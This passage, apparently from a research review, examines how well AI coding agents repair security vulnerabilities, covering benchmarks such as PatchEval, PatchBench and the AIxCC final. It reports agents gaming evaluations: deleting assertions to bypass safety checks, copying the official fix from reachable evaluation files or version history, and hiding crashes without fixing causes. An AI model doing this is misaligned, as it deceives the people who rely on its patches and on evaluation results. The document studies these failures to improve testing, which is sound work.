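Incomplete fixes probably account for much of the rest, because of how developers write the new tests. Yu, Shi and colleagues examined such tests for 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects, including all ten C and C++ projects in the Northwestern study. Developers typically run the fixed program on the input that caused the crash and record the correct behaviour, so the test mainly checks something that was already broken before the repair.

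Yu, Shi and colleagues also sorted the failures in their own experiment. Three repair systems, each run with two models, tried to fix every vulnerability five times with each model. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42%) failed the maintainers' tests.

| Reason for failure | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right place, but the patch violates the program's specification | 680 (54%) | The error added to `range()` |
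| The patch changes a different function from the official fix | 515 (41%) | A check added where Python crashed, when the mistake was in earlier code that treated a required attribute as optional |
| Poor coding practice | 55 (4%) | An overflow check that the compiler may remove |

Disruption is most likely in the first group, which makes up 23% of the apparent fixes and 11% of all 6,270 attempts. These figures aren't disruption rates, because the group includes patches like the one for `range()`, which probably broke nothing that worked, and patches in the other two groups may also have caused disruption.

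Some tests are strict enough to reject valid patches, but neither study counts how many they reject. One test for the XML library libxml2 compares the program's error output with a stored message, so a patch that safely rejected the same file with a differently worded error would fail. But a test for Python accepts any error of the right type.

A correct patch can also fail because of how the evaluator adds the tests. In the web framework Fiber, an agent fixed the bug and updated a test in a file that the maintainers had also changed. The evaluator couldn't combine the two sets of edits, so it recorded a failure. In one full run, such conflicts affected about 32% of cases. Le and colleagues' system now restores those files before adding the maintainers' tests, so this problem should not affect the results above.

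The maintainers' tests also let some bad patches through. Yu, Shi and colleagues compared the 1,702 passing patches with the official fixes and judged 74% to be equivalent. But 172 patches (10%) bypassed a safety check instead of fixing the fault. Some deleted an *assertion*, a line that halts the program when a condition that should always hold is false.

### Telling the agent how to build and test

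An agent can use a project's tests only if it knows how to run them. Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4 the same 112 bugs with and without the scripts for building the project and running its regression tests. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, the scripts raised the share of crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%. They made little difference in Go and Rust, where most projects use the same standard commands.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* described this as a 20-point rise in the success rate, but "success" meant only that the crash had stopped. With the instructions, the number of C and C++ patches that stopped the crash rose from 18 to 23, and the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose from 7 to 9. About 61% of the patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests, both with and without the instructions. The number that passed the regression tests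 fell from 23 to 22. With one run per bug, differences this small could be due to chance.

Showing the agent the attack had a similar effect. For the 62 Go bugs, the proof-of-concept input was a short, readable program. When the agent could see it, the agent stopped 59 crashes instead of 43, but the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The share of apparent fixes that failed those tests rose from 40% to 49%. One would expect this if the agent stops working once the attack fails. For the C and C++ bugs, where the input was usually a file of raw data, showing it to the agent changed neither the number of crashes stopped nor the number of patches that passed.

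### PatchEval: feedback from both kinds of test

*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sent test results back to the model, whereas instructions leave the agent to decide whether to run tests. It used 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, and counted a repair only if the attack failed and the function tests passed. Each model had one attempt without feedback, and could revise its patch for up to five rounds when it received feedback.

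The feedback came from security tests and function tests, and included compiler errors. The table shows five of the 13 models and agents, all of which were told which function was vulnerable.

| Model or agent | Repaired without feedback | Attack stopped but function tests failed, without feedback | Repaired with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 8 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 | 12 | 65 |
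| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 | 6 | 122 |
| SWE-Agent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 8 | 105 |
| OpenHands, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 3 | 129 |

Feedback also helped when the agents had to find the vulnerable function themselves. SWE-Agent's repairs rose from 32 to 87, and OpenHands's from 43 to 82. Most of the benefit came in the first five rounds. Allowing Gemini ten rounds raised its total only from 122 to 134.

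Without feedback, all 13 models and agents produced some disruptive patches. Of the patches that stopped the attack, 5% to 23% failed the function tests, or 1% to 5% of all attempts. In one case, a web server stored the results of recent logins so that it didn't have to check each password again, and an attacker could forge one of these results. The model's patch stopped the attack by removing the password from each stored result's label, but a wrong password could then match the stored result of a correct login. A function test caught this by logging in with the right password and then with a wrong one.

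Wei and colleagues don't report how many disruptive patches remained after feedback, but their figures show that feedback mainly helped the models stop attacks. Gemini's single attempts produced only 6 patches that stopped the attack but failed the function tests, yet feedback added 70 repairs. At least 64 of those must therefore have been for vulnerabilities where the single attempt had not stopped the attack. The experiment thus provides little evidence about how well function tests prevent disruption.

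The same tests also graded the final patches, so some of the extra repairs may be overfitted to those tests, and there were no separate tests to check this. Coverage was also incomplete. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* reports that only 176 of the 230 vulnerabilities have function tests.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Case Study of LLM for Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Kulsum, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 compiler errors, the names of failed function tests, and reports from security tests. When they removed all this feedback, the share of patches that passed every test fell from 64% to 34%. They didn't remove each kind separately, so this result also doesn't show how much the function tests contributed.

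### Repairs that fail only on function

The May 2026 study of security holes in applications built around language models gives a clearer measure of disruption. Its researchers kept a functional test only if both the vulnerable version and the officially fixed one passed it, so a patch that fails such a test has broken something that worked before. They also wrote several variants of each attack, so that a patch that blocks only one exact string would be less likely to pass.

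Five repair agents, each paired with four models, attempted up to 41 of these vulnerabilities. From the published counts, we can convert the disruption range given earlier, 11.3% to 24.8% of failed repairs, into shares of all attempts and of apparent fixes.

| Agent | Attempts | Repaired | Attack stopped, normal use broken | Of failed repairs | Of all attempts | Of apparent fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
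| Aider | 164 | 31 | 15 | 11.3% | 9% | 33% |
| SWE-agent | 164 | 56 | 25 | 23.1% | 15% | 31% |
| OpenHands | 164 | 54 | 26 | 23.6% | 16% | 33% |
| AutoCodeRover | 140 | 33 | 26 | 24.3% | 19% | 44% |
| Agentless | 140 | 27 | 28 | 24.8% | 20% | 51% |

When Aider stopped an attack, it broke normal use about as often as SWE-agent and OpenHands did. Such breakage made up a much smaller share of Aider's failed repairs than of the other tools', but only because Aider had so many other failures. Agentless broke something in just over half of its apparent fixes.

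One failure closely resembles the letters-only filter. In LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting language models to data, a model writes database queries and the software runs them. An attacker could get the model to write an `ATTACH DATABASE` command, which creates files on the server. The agent's patch rejected queries containing certain dangerous words, so it also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The developers instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous action but still allow ordinary reads.

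These rates are higher than those in PatchEval, but these vulnerabilities are also unusually hard to fix without affecting normal use, because the software has to accept most of a language model's output and refuse only the dangerous part.

### Tests the agent can run and tests held back

A test that the agent can run during the repair may change the patch, as Wynter's deletion check did. But the agent may do only enough to pass the test. Suppose the shop adds a visible test for the name Smith-Jones. The agent could allow hyphens in its letters-only filter, and the filter would still reject García, a name that worked before the repair.

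A held-back search for García would show that the patch fails. The search couldn't help the agent write a better patch, but the shop would know not to install this one. If the shop then told the agent about the failure, the agent could add "í" to the permitted letters, so the shop would need a different held-back test to judge the next patch.

Held-back tests can change results considerably. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. Of these patches, 20% failed the new tests, and the top-ranked agent dropped to fifth place.

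The agent must have no access to the held-back tests or the official fix. In an early version of Le and colleagues' system, an agent found the official patch in a folder of evaluation files and submitted identical edits. The researchers now keep those files where the agent can't read them and delete the project's version history before the agent starts. In a trial where they kept the history, another agent copied most of its patch from an older fix for a related bug.

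Maintainers' tests are useful for comparing agents on old bugs, but a new bug has none, because developers write them alongside the official fix. A team repairing a new bug could let the agent run the ordinary regression tests and hold back a smaller set of benign inputs that pass through the affected code. Someone at the shop would still have to think of including a name like García. Where a correct fix already exists, Shen and colleagues rely less on people thinking of the right inputs by comparing the patched program's output with that of the correctly fixed program.

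## PatchBench: comparing a patched program's output with that of a correct fix

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in September 2026, automates this comparison with a correct fix. In the shop, this would mean running many names through both the patched search and the correct one, and reporting any name that gives different results. The benchmark has 213 repair tasks from 32 open-source C and C++ projects, and the researchers used it to test 11 repair agents.

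### Crashes far from their cause

Every task starts with a crash. A *sanitizer*, a tool that watches a running program for memory errors, stops the program when it detects one and lists the functions active at that moment. This list is called the crash stack. The mistake that caused the error may be in code that finished running earlier and so isn't on the list.

Agents tend to edit the code where the crash appears. Shen and colleagues first ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities that tests each patch by replaying one proof-of-concept input. The agent passed 97.3% of the tasks. The developers had fixed code outside the crash stack in 92 tasks, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks stopped the crash by editing a function on the stack.

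PatchBench contains only vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the crash stack, so its failure rates are probably higher than they would be for a typical mix of vulnerabilities.

About a quarter of the patches that three agents wrote for SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' fixes, which the models may have seen in training. To prevent copying, Shen and colleagues moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, for instance by renaming variables and restructuring loops. The share of near copies then fell to between 0% and 1.4%. The researchers also checked every developer fix by hand and dropped tasks where the fix missed the cause. They removed unrelated changes from the remaining fixes, which left a clean *reference patch* for each task.

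The agent receives the code, the sanitizer's report, the proof-of-concept input and two commands, one to compile the program and one to replay the input. The agent is told to write a functionally correct fix, but neither command tests for functional correctness. Unless the agent finds and runs the project's tests itself, it gets feedback only on whether the patch stops the attack.

### How PatchBench checks a patch

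A *fuzzer* generates many inputs and runs a program on each. PatchBench fuzzes the vulnerable program for 20 minutes per task. For the first ten minutes, a targeted fuzzer starts from the proof-of-concept input and follows the same route through the code before branching off, so its inputs run the code that a patch is likely to change. An ordinary fuzzer then explores more widely for another ten minutes. The targeted fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, and the ordinary one found 4.

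PatchBench then runs every input on both the vulnerable program and the program with the reference patch. Inputs that trigger the reported error only in the vulnerable program form the crashing set, and inputs that cause no error in either program form the benign set. The agent's patch must pass four checks.

1. **Crashing inputs.** No input in the crashing set may still cause a sanitizer error. The program can either reject the input or process it.
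2. **New errors.** No benign input may cause a sanitizer error.
3. **Output.** On each benign input, the program must produce the same output as it does with the reference patch. Depending on the project, the output may be decoded values, generated files or the results of function calls.
4. **Unit tests.** The program must pass every project test that passes with the reference patch.

Some programs give a different output each time they run, so PatchBench runs the reference version three times and discards any input whose output varies. Fuzzers also produce a lot of nonsense, and two programs that both reject it look identical. A search for random letters in the shop would find no orders with either the correct fix or the letters-only filter. The chemistry library RDKit would have rejected all the raw fuzzer inputs in one task, so the researchers wrapped each input in the minimum text that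 the file format requires.

If the inputs were customers' names, the output check would catch the letters-only filter, because the correct fix returns Smith-Jones's orders and the filter returns an error. But PatchBench would accept the filter's rejection of O'Brien. That name crashed the old search, so it is in the crashing set, where any result except a crash is acceptable. Maintainers' tests are stricter on such inputs. The `range()` patch failed them because it returned an error instead of the correct numbers.

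### Why the standard is a correct fix

A bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows why Shen and colleagues don't use the old program as the standard. When a Ruby program calls a function with up to 14 arguments, mruby passes them individually. With 15 or more, it packs them into one array. The compiler, which prepares the call, and the virtual machine, which carries it out, must both follow this rule. For one kind of assignment, the compiler miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked, so the virtual machine treated the first argument as the array and read memory it shouldn't have.

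The developers corrected the compiler's count. An agent instead made the virtual machine check that the first argument was an array, which stopped the reported crash. But when the first argument is an array, the check passes, the virtual machine unpacks that one argument as if it held all 15, and the program calculates an answer from the wrong values.

The old program makes the same mistake on that input without crashing. A comparison with the old program would therefore pass the agent's patch and flag the developers' patch for changing the answer.

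A difference from the correct fix isn't always a mistake. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that two valid patches may return different permissible outputs, or behave differently on inputs for which no behavior is specified. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) had a language model write tests to distinguish agents' patches from the developers' fixes. The tests found a difference in 29.6% of the patches that had passed the benchmark. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged only 28.6% certainly incorrect.

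PatchBench reduces the risk of rejecting valid patches by comparing only the program's final output. AutoPatchBench, a similar benchmark that Meta released in April 2025, compares the program's internal values after the patched function returns, which can differ between two correct programs. Security experts checked 44 AutoPatchBench patches by hand. AutoPatchBench's comparison had accepted all 5 correct patches and 7 of the 39 wrong ones. Five correct patches are too few to estimate how often it would reject a valid one.

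### Results

On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but passed all four checks in only 45.3%. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.2% of tasks and passed all four checks in 59.2%. The table shows eight of the 11 agents. Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck are systems from the AIxCC competition. In the last two columns, "behaviour wrong" means that a patch prevented crashes on every crashing input but failed at least one of the other three checks.

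| Agent | Original crash stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | All checks passed | Behaviour wrong, of all tasks | Behaviour wrong, of patches that stopped every crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 19% | 25% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 23% | 32% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 17% | 28% |
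| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 15% | 27% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 28% | 40% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% | 27% | 42% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 10% | 26% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% | 21% | 31% |

Replaying only the original input would give a misleading ranking of the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks. RoboDuck's patched programs behaved wrongly in the smallest share of tasks, mainly because it produced so few working patches. Its software ends a run if a patch fails to apply, and the model can also stop trying when its confidence is low.

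The last two columns only approximate service disruption rates. They include patches like the one for mruby, which left an old wrong answer in place and took nothing away from users. They also leave out patches that damaged the program's behaviour but failed to handle one of the crashing inputs.

*CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a repair system and reports a similar share of bad patches. The researchers read all 51 patches that passed a replay of the proof-of-concept input and found that 17 (33%) broke intended functionality.

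### What each behaviour check caught

| Check | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| No new errors on benign inputs | 95.7% |
| Same output as the reference patch | 75.5% |
| Unit tests | 79.9% |

These percentages are of all 213 tasks, including those where the agent never stopped the crash. RoboDuck passed all three behaviour checks in 51.6% of tasks, more than the 46.5% in which it stopped the original crash. Most of the damage evidently did not involve new memory errors, so a team that only fuzzes the patched program for crashes would miss it.

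About 95% to 97% of patches passed the regression tests in the Northwestern study. PatchBench's unit tests caught more, possibly because each transplanted flaw sits in a newer version of its project, whose tests may already include those that the maintainers wrote for the original fix.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of output comparison by removing that check and keeping the others. The share of tasks counted as solved rose by 8.1 percentage points on average, from 45.3% to about 53%. The increase ranged from 4.7 points for RoboDuck to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5. The average increase is much smaller than the 24.5% of attempts that failed the output check, because most of those attempts also failed another check.

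The researchers then read all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output check. Every one was wrong, compared with 28.6% in Wang and colleagues' study. The reference patches in PatchBench contain only the repair, whereas the issue descriptions in SWE-bench often allow several reasonable behaviours. Shen and colleagues reviewed only Codex's patches this way, so the output check may have rejected some valid patches from other agents.

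Some faulty patches also passed all four checks. According to a manual review, 7.1% of the accepted patches from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis left the cause partly unfixed. These patches changed the program in ways that none of the test inputs exercised. Excluding them would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%. Fuzzing can't cover every path through a program, and a task needs only one benign input with comparable output to qualify for the benchmark, so the comparison may cover little of the program's behavior for some tasks.

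### Four kinds of faulty patch

Shen and colleagues examined patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. They sorted them into four groups.

The most common fault was **a guard at the crash site**, which accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 such patches and 47 of Claude Code's 87. The agent adds a bounds check, an early return or a similar guard at the place the sanitizer reported. In one RDKit task, Codex enlarged a list just before the program would have written past its end. With other inputs, the same bad values reached different lists, and the program still crashed. Such patches are incomplete fixes, like the exact-match guard.

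**Some patches change the wrong part of the code and alter the output.** Assimp is a library that reads 3D models, which consist of many small flat faces. In one task, a loop sometimes skipped a face without advancing its counter, and the program eventually wrote past the end of its memory. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces and the layout that the library returned. Of the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output check, 15 belong to this group.

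nDPI is a library that identifies which application produced a stream of network traffic. It can't decrypt traffic protected by TLS, the encryption used for secure websites. According to its developer, ntop, it instead extracts details such as the site's certificate, and other companies build web filters and intrusion detectors on nDPI. One task involved an overflow in the code that copies these details. Buttercup prevented the overflow by deleting the entire block that extracts them, but any filter that relied on those details would have lost them.

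In the earlier example of a program that releases the same memory twice, known as a *double free*, deletion is a reasonable repair:

```
free(buffer);
/* ... */
free(buffer);   /* the patch deletes this line */
```

After the deletion, the program still releases the memory once and loses nothing, as long as it always reaches the first `free`. If it sometimes skips that line, the deletion creates a memory leak. Both the nDPI patch and this one remove the operation that crashed, but they differ in whether the program still needs what the deleted code did.

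Shen and colleagues don't say how many patches were deletions, so PatchBench provides no feature removal rate. Their other figures set a rough upper limit on harmful deletions. If each faulty patch belongs to one main group, subtracting the 41 guards and the 18 patches that failed only the output check leaves at most 22 harmful deletions in Codex's 213 attempts (10%). Some of the guards may also have disabled a function by returning early.

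The output check caught 18 patches that the other checks missed, and none of them was a deletion. Any harmful deletions by Codex therefore also failed another check, and comparing outputs was useful mainly for catching subtler damage.

In an experiment with AutoPatchBench, Meta also found that models sometimes removed or changed code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause. Meta calls this "cheating" and found it more common when a model had to retry within the same conversation. Meta suggests letting the model reply that it cannot fix the bug, though this might also reduce the number of successful repairs.

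In **over-broad rejection**, the new check rejects legitimate inputs along with the crashing one, as the letters-only filter does. Three of the 18 Codex patches do this. Agents usually make the opposite mistake and write checks that are too narrow.

*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an extreme example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. OpenSC converts a name into a number and uses the number as a position in a list, but it didn't check that the list was long enough until the developers patched it. The conversion function returns zero when it succeeds. Sarker and Lahiri made a faulty version of the patch that also treated zero as a failure, so it rejected every valid name. The faulty patch still compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, although testing it with any valid name would have exposed the fault.

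### A larger budget barely helped

Each agent could spend up to $5 per task, except Atlantis, which runs four groups of agents and could spend up to $20. Shen and colleagues gave three of the agents $25 per task to test whether the spending limit was hurting their performance.

| Agent | Solved with $5 | Best result with up to $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% |
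| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% |

Codex reached its maximum at the $15 limit, where it solved five more of the 213 tasks than at $5. Even with the $5 limit, these agents ran out of money in fewer than 9% of tasks. In the rest they stopped on their own, most likely because the crash no longer occurred and they had no sign that the program's behaviour was wrong.

More attempts help an agent stop the crash. In Meta's experiment, Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 patches that passed the replay, 44 of them on the first attempt, and the total was still rising at the tenth. But the replay was the model's only test apart from compiling, and most of the patches were wrong.

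### When there is no correct fix yet

Sarker and Lahiri measured how well the old program serves as the standard when no reference patch exists. They used 385 patches for memory errors in C and C++ programs, all of which stopped the known crash. Only 134 were correct, and the other 251 were wrong versions the researchers made by altering the developers' fixes, for example by reversing a condition.

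The system needs benign inputs that reach the patched code. It runs the old and patched programs on each input, compares the values that the affected function writes, and flags the patch if those values differ. The results depended heavily on where the inputs came from.

| Source of the benign inputs | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic changes to the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
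| A language model that sees the code and the crash | 46% | 16% |
| A language model that first predicts how this patch changes behaviour | 64% | 18% |
| The predictions for all patches, tried on every patch | 71% | 30% |

Running the inputs and checking only for new crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. Also comparing the patched program's behaviour with that of a correct fix raised this to 64%. Agents' real mistakes may be harder or easier to detect than these artificial ones.

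Using the old program as the standard causes false alarms. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of them to weaknesses in their tool. In many of the other cases, the developers had probably changed the program's behaviour on purpose. For example, one OpenSC fix made the program stop and report an error after a failed operation, where the old version had continued. When the researchers required stronger evidence of a visible change, false alarms fell from 18% to 13%, and the system still caught 62% of the wrong patches.

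Suppose a team has 100 patches that stop a crash, and half of them are wrong. At the 64% and 18% rates, the comparison flags 32 wrong patches and 9 correct ones. Of the 59 it doesn't flag, 18 are wrong. A developer can examine the 41 flagged patches using the input that exposed each difference. An autonomous system without a developer would have to discard all 41, including the 9 correct patches, and would still install the 18 wrong ones that weren't flagged.

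## Human review of 630 patches for bugs from the AIxCC competition

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects, where the organisers had planted most of the bugs. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the final in *SoK*.

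DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a patch as a change that removes the vulnerability while preserving the software's intended functionality. It bans "Superman defenses", such as fixing a double free by deleting every call to `free`. A patch that left the vulnerability in place lowered the team's accuracy score. A patch that failed the functional tests scored nothing but didn't reduce accuracy, because developers routinely revise a patch after a failed test.

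### Ten agents, 63 crashes

In early 2026, members of Team Atlanta, which had won the competition, tested commercial coding agents on bugs from it. Their paper, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), covers ten configurations, each pairing an agent framework (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI or GitHub Copilot) with one of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Every configuration attempted the same 63 crashes, from a set of 24 projects. Zhang, Park and colleagues counted 28 of the 63 in three projects (Wireshark, PDFBox and POI) and no planted bugs in 7 others.

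The agent received the code, the proof-of-concept input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts at a patch. After each one, a script applied the patch, compiled the program, ran the project's existing tests and replayed the input. If any step failed, the agent got the error output and could try again, so it had feedback on both whether the input still triggered the bug and whether the program still passed its tests.

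People then read all 630 patches and cross-checked 456 of them. They classed a patch as wrong if it passed every automatic check but didn't correctly fix the vulnerability or damaged something else.

| Configuration | Passed every automatic check | Correct, of 63 | Wrong, of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 baseline) | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| Weakest in 2026 | about 60 | about 36 | about 40% |
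| Best in 2026 | about 56 | about 45 | about 20% |

The 2026 figures in the first column are calculated from the other two columns, which Team Atlanta rounded. They suggest that the weakest configuration passed the automatic checks at least as often as the best ones, so a team without human reviewers would have had no reason to prefer the best configurations.

The improvement since 2025 may be larger than it looks, because Zhang, Park and colleagues ran the baseline three times and counted a bug as fixed if any run fixed it, whereas the 2026 configurations had one run each. With only one run each, a gap of a few patches between two of the 2026 configurations could easily be due to chance.

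The choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework. When Copilot ran another company's model, it often did as well as that company's own framework or better. The framework made a bigger difference in BountyBench, but that comparison included simple custom agents, while all four frameworks here are commercial products.

### What the reviewers found wrong

The reviewers sorted the 145 wrong patches by fault. Some patches had more than one, so the counts add up to 155.

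| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality altered or broken | 55 | A null check with an early return that skips later work |
| Symptom treated, cause left | 38 | A larger buffer, when the mistake was in calculating the size |
| Guard too weak or incomplete | 28 | A size limit that still allows huge memory requests |
| Wrong function or type | 15 | Trusting a packet length that the attacker supplies |
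| Wrong security strategy | 15 | A list of allowed protocols in Log4j |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | – |

The 55 patches in the first row are 9% of the 630 runs. Team Atlanta didn't publish the total number of patches that passed, but if each configuration correctly fixed between 36 and 45 bugs, the 55 are roughly 10% of those that passed. Both percentages cover only disruption that the projects' tests missed. If the tests caught the damage and the agent never repaired it, the run counts as an ordinary failure.

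Zhang, Park and colleagues found similar faults in the patches from their 2025 agents. One patch to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours, because the colour conversion also uses neighbouring pixels. Another changed how Commons Compress unpacks archives containing relative links, which identify a file by its position relative to the link, such as "the file next to this one". The patch rewrote these links as full paths, when it only needed to check that they didn't point outside the folder. The links would probably break if a user later moved the unpacked folder.

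Tests written for the particular bug may prevent many wrong patches. Kim and colleagues examined the 42 patches that Team Atlanta's system had submitted in the final. Only 1 of the 28 patches for bugs that the organisers had planted, which came with functional tests, was wrong, compared with 10 of the 14 for unintended bugs, which had no such tests. One of those 14 patches wrapped a data parser in an exception handler that returned nothing whenever the parser failed, without fixing the fault in the parser.

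The two groups of bugs may differ in other ways, so the tests may not explain the whole difference. The rate of 1 in 28 is also surprisingly low compared with the 20% to 40% in the later experiment. When Zhang, Park and colleagues ran MultiRetrieval, one of the agents in Team Atlanta's system, on all 63 planted bugs, 26 of its 57 passing patches were wrong. In the final, the system mostly patched bugs it had found, which were probably easier to fix. The reviewers may also have applied different standards.

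### A correct check in the wrong place

In the early-return example, several agents noticed that a pointer could be null (point to nothing) and correctly added a check. But they also made the function return at that point, which skipped the rest of its work.

The invented shop could have the same fault. Suppose its order page takes a discount off orders over £50 if the customer has a voucher. The programmer forgot that some customers have no voucher, so their large orders crash the page. An agent adds the first two lines of this function:

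```
void show_order(Order *order) {
    if (order->voucher == NULL)
        return;
    if (order->total > 50)
        apply_discount(order->voucher);   /* crashed here */
    print_items(order);
}
```

The crash is gone, but the page now lists no items for anyone without a voucher. Their large orders used to crash and now come up blank, which is an incomplete fix. Their small orders used to display properly, because the program never looked at the voucher, and those come up blank too. That is a service disruption. The correct patch would skip only the discount:

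```
    if (order->total > 50 && order->voucher != NULL)
        apply_discount(order->voucher);
```

The shop's regression tests pass with either patch if every order in them has a voucher, and a deletion check like Wynter's would report nothing. A reviewer has to check what the function does after the `return` and for which customers.

### Log4j: when the right fix disables a feature

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to write log messages. In 2021, its developers learned of a flaw, called Log4Shell, that made it treat some text inside those messages as instructions. If a message contained `${jndi:...}`, Log4j looked up the value through JNDI, a Java service that can fetch objects from other computers. If the shop had logged its searches with Log4j, a visitor could have typed such an instruction into the search box and run code on the shop's server.

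One of the competition's bugs recreates it. In DARPA's *Brick Pony*, a page about the challenge, the organisers explain that they added a setting, `ENABLE_JNDI`, which should not be true by default. The intended fix is therefore to switch off JNDI lookups. Many agents instead kept the lookups and restricted them to a list of allowed protocols (methods of contacting another computer). The reviewers judged these patches wrong and held that the correct fix was to disable the lookups entirely.

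Log4j's own history supports the reviewers, though the agents' approach was a reasonable first idea. Log4j's developers had started with something similar. According to the release announcement, version 2.15.0 limited JNDI to three protocols by default, restricted what two of them could fetch, and stopped Log4j from acting on lookups in messages unless the user turned this on. The release left a hole in some less common configurations. TechTarget's *Log4j gets a second update as security woes pile up* reports that the hole's severity score rose from 3.7 to 9.0 out of 10 after security experts found further attacks, including ways to run code. Version 2.16 disabled JNDI by default and removed message lookups altogether (The Register, 2021).

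It also creates a problem for any rule that forbids an agent to remove functionality. Disabling JNDI lookups is the correct fix, but it removes a working feature that some users may have relied on. Compared with the old program, this fix disrupts the service more than the list of protocols does, so a strict rule would reject it and accept the less secure patch.

The set includes other bugs of this kind besides Log4j. Zhang, Park and colleagues name three planted backdoors, code that exists only to let an attacker in, for which deletion is the whole repair. If a check reports that this code is missing, that is no reason to restore it.

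Wynter's deletion check largely avoids this problem because it covers only files that the pull request has just added. For older code, a softer rule seems better. It could require the agent to report and explain each removal, and to prefer a switch to a deletion. With a switch, an owner who needs the lookups can turn them back on and accept the risk. Deleting code can also break more than the agent intended. For users who couldn't upgrade, the Apache Log4j project suggested removing two classes from the library, and warned that removing one of them would stop two other components from working.

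DARPA's rules are similar. They ban unrealistic patches that hide a problem but don't ban removal itself, so someone still has to decide which removals are realistic.

### Four patches the reviewers couldn't agree on

Reviewers disagreed about 4 of the 145 patches. Team Atlanta describes these as reasonable but imperfect, and thinks developers might disagree about them too. Counting all four as correct would barely change the results.

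There were probably more than four debatable cases, because the team cross-checked only 456 of the 630 patches and couldn't find disagreements about the rest. Reviewers can also agree on a debatable patch because they share an assumption about what the software is for. In the Log4j case, a developer whose program depended on JNDI might have preferred the list of protocols, at least until the second flaw came out.

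### Choosing among several agents' patches

Reading 630 patches is slow, so Team Atlanta also tested whether a model could do some of the judging. For each vulnerability, the researchers collected patches from several agents and kept those that had passed the automatic checks. They asked Copilot, running GPT-5.3 Codex, to choose the patch most likely to be correct. They told the model that every candidate had passed the tests and that some might still be wrong, but gave it no other guidance. People had already classified every patch, so the researchers could score the model's choices without further human review.

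They tried this with three to ten candidates. On vulnerabilities where at least one candidate was wrong, the chosen patches were correct more often than any single agent's for almost every number of candidates, and tied with the best agent's for seven and eight. Across all vulnerabilities, selection matched or beat the best agent in the group. Three candidates gave the best average results. One trial with eight did better by one patch, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of agents, so three is the best value.

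Selection may work because the differences between patches show where to look. A model that sees only the shop's early-return patch finds a sensible null check and has to work out that the `return` does harm. If it also sees a patch that checks for the voucher without returning, the `return` stands out as the main difference, and the model can check whether the function should stop there. Comparing patches would also reveal that one agent had deleted a whole block when two others had changed one line in it. Team Atlanta similarly suggests that a clean fix stands out beside patches that add redundant checks or touch unrelated code, but didn't test this explanation.

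Giving a model several candidate patches can't help when they all share a mistake, and agents often make the same mistakes. The 145 wrong patches were for only 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. If they had been spread at random across the 630 runs, only about 5 vulnerabilities would have had no wrong patches, rather than 29. For Log4j, many agents chose a list of protocols, so a model could easily receive three such lists and no patch that disabled the lookups. Even if it received the patch from the one agent that disabled them, it might see that patch as a destructive outlier.

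The evidence for having a model select among candidate patches is also weaker than the number of patches suggests. Every trial drew on the same single run of each configuration, so a different number of candidates might work best in a second set of runs. Team Atlanta scored only whether the chosen patch was correct, and didn't report how often the model avoided the 55 patches that altered functionality.

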